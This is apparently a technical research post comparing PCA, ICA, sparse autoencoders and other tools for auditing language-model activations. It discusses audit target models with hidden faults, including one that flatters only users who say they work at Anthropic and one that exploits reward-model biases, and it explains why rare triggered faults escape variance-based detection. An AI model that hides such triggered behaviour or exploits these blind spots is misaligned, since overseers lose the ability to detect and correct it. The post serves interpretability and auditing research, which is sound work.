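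They also tested the effect of keeping activations near the assistant end. If v is the axis, with length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the change is

h ← h + max(τ − h · v, 0) v

An activation at position 3 with τ = 5 moves up by 2, and one already above 5 doesn't move. Applying this rule at several layers reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the figure probably overstates the reduction a little.

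#### Why this is weak evidence for PCA in audits

The researchers applied PCA to average activations from prompts they had designed to vary the model's character. This is very different from applying it to activations from ordinary text, which also vary with topic and grammar. On ordinary chat data, these components explained only 19–34% of the variance.

Lu and colleagues also stopped using the principal component for their main experiments. Instead, they subtracted the average activation of the roles from that of the normal assistant. This direction was within 45 degrees of the first component at the middle layer of each model, and the two worked about equally well. They recommend the difference between averages because another model's first component might not follow the same property. This difference was also a better choice than PCA in AxBench.

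The axis measures how far a model has moved from its normal character. If the fault is part of that character, as it is in the model that exploits reward-model biases, the activations could stay at the assistant end throughout.

### What a coder discards and an auditor needs

A compression coder is designed to keep the average error small, so it can drop an axis with little variance. But that axis could hold the only sign of a very rare event that an auditor may be looking for.

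Suppose a feature has strength 10 when it fires, and fires on one token in 100,000. With p = 0.00001, it adds a variance of

p(1 − p) × 10² ≈ 0.001

If most axes have a variance of about 1, PCA would rank an axis that carries only this feature near the bottom. Dropping that axis would add only 0.001 to the average squared error, so it would be the right choice for compression.

ICA might find the same feature easily, because it ignores variance and looks for unusual distributions. The excess kurtosis of an on-off feature is

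1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

which is about 100,000 here. But this assumes that nothing else varies along the axis. If there is also some Gaussian background, the kurtosis falls quickly:

| Background variance | Total variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 830 |
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the feature is still ten standard deviations above the background whenever it fires. The difficulty is finding its direction. Someone who already knew the direction could spot the feature at once by reading the strongest examples.

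#### Ten examples in a million tokens

ICA Lens uses a million activations per layer, which would contain only about ten firings of this feature. With so few, ICA can fail to distinguish a real feature from chance.

Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so a whitened activation has a typical length of √2,304 = 48. If ICA points an axis directly at one token's activation, that token has a value of 48 on the axis and adds 48⁴ / 1,000,000 = 5.3 to the average fourth power over 1,000,000 tokens. ICA could therefore find axes with an excess kurtosis of about 5 even in pure Gaussian noise, far more than the 0.1 in the last row of the table. In Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries, the excess kurtosis would be about 67.

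The log cosh function that ICA Lens uses reduces this risk but is less sensitive to the rare feature. With a background variance of 1, the feature changes the average of log cosh by about 0.0002, which is smaller than the random error of about 0.0004 in a million-token sample.

An auditor can improve the chance of finding the feature by choosing text in which it fires more often. If it fired on 1% of tokens, it would add a variance of 0.99, and its excess kurtosis would be about 23 even with a background variance of 1, so both PCA and ICA would be much more likely to find it. The role prompts in *The Assistant Axis* similarly make differences in character common enough for PCA to find.

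To choose the text, an auditor has to guess what triggers the fault, which can be hard. In one *AuditBench* example, the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use activations helped to find this. A tool that made the model write users' messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

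Some faults are common, such as flattery, which the investigator could reliably find through ordinary chat because it appeared in ordinary answers. An auditor has less need of activations in such cases, so a method that finds only common, high-variance features would help least with the rare faults that auditors most need help finding.

### What a rotated basis would cost an auditor

The tools differ in how much preparation they need and in how much an auditor has to read:

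| Tool | Preparation | What the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | A covariance matrix for each layer | At most 2,304 axes per layer of Gemma-2-2B |
| ICA | A million activations for each layer | At most 2,304 axes per layer of Gemma-2-2B |
| Public SAE | 4–16 billion tokens for each SAE | 16,384 latents or more |
| NLA | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | A text of up to several hundred tokens for each activation |

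A million activations from Gemma-2-2B take up about 9 gigabytes. According to Liu and Han, the project that produced the public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations, although that covers hundreds of SAEs.

Labelling also takes time. If a person needed five minutes for each label, 2,304 ICA axes would take 192 hours and 16,384 latents would take 1,365. Labelling both ends of every ICA axis could double the 192 hours. In practice an auditor would look only at the axes or latents that are active on suspicious text, which makes the difference smaller.

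The cheapest alternative may be to ignore activations and have an AI agent experiment on edited prompts. An investigation of this kind by Karvonen and colleagues involves 5 to 15 experiments and costs $1–2. It tests causes directly, but someone or something must first have noticed a behaviour to investigate.

#### Would the axes stay the same?

A label is useful for monitoring only if the axis it describes still exists after a refit. PCA's leading axes should be stable when their variances are far apart, but the others may not be. For Gaussian data, sampling error rotates two neighbouring axes by roughly

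√(λ₁λ₂ / n) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

radians, where λ₁ and λ₂ are their variances and n is the number of activations. With a million activations and variances that differ by 1%, this is about 6 degrees. If they differ by 0.1%, the directions within that plane are essentially arbitrary.

The order and sign of ICA's axes are arbitrary in every fit, so the auditor would have to match old axes to new ones before reusing any labels. Under the relaxed rule in ICA Lens, up to 115 of 2,304 axes may not have settled, and it is unclear whether even the settled ones would reappear in a fit to different text. The rare feature would be a difficult case because it would fire only about five times in each half of a million-token sample.

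ICA Lens halves the number of axes for a difficult layer, which could remove a rare feature. The standard version of FastICA reduces the number of axes by keeping only the principal components with the largest variance. It would then drop an axis that carried only the rare feature before searching for unusual distributions.

### Checking the labels of SAE latents

The most practical result for auditors so far is that ICA can expose incomplete labels on public SAEs, such as "positive affirmations and encouragement", the label of the latent discussed earlier.

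Liu and Han's other example is a latent in GPT-2 Small whose public label described numerical values and symbols in mathematics or programming. The closest ICA component was labelled "conditional repetition", and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the latent's. That label suggested looking for repeated or template-like text outside code, and the latent fired there too. An auditor relying on the public label would have misread those activations as signs of mathematics or code.

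The comparison gives good reason to doubt the old label, but the replacement, "conditional repetition", still needs testing because the annotators had only low confidence in it.

Two cases also can't show how often public labels are wrong. For each of three models, Liu and Han checked the annotated components with the lowest, median and highest similarity to an SAE latent. On the text that activated each component most, the closest latent was also active in all six median and high cases, but in none of the three low ones. So ICA can help check a latent only when ICA and the SAE have found similar directions.

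An auditor can also use ICA to find associations worth investigating. In the input embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B, "queen" and "actress" both had a strong component for women, while "king" and "actor" had no component for men among their five strongest. An auditor concerned about gender bias might follow this up. But "father" had a component for men, and the embeddings alone can't show whether the difference affects what the model writes.
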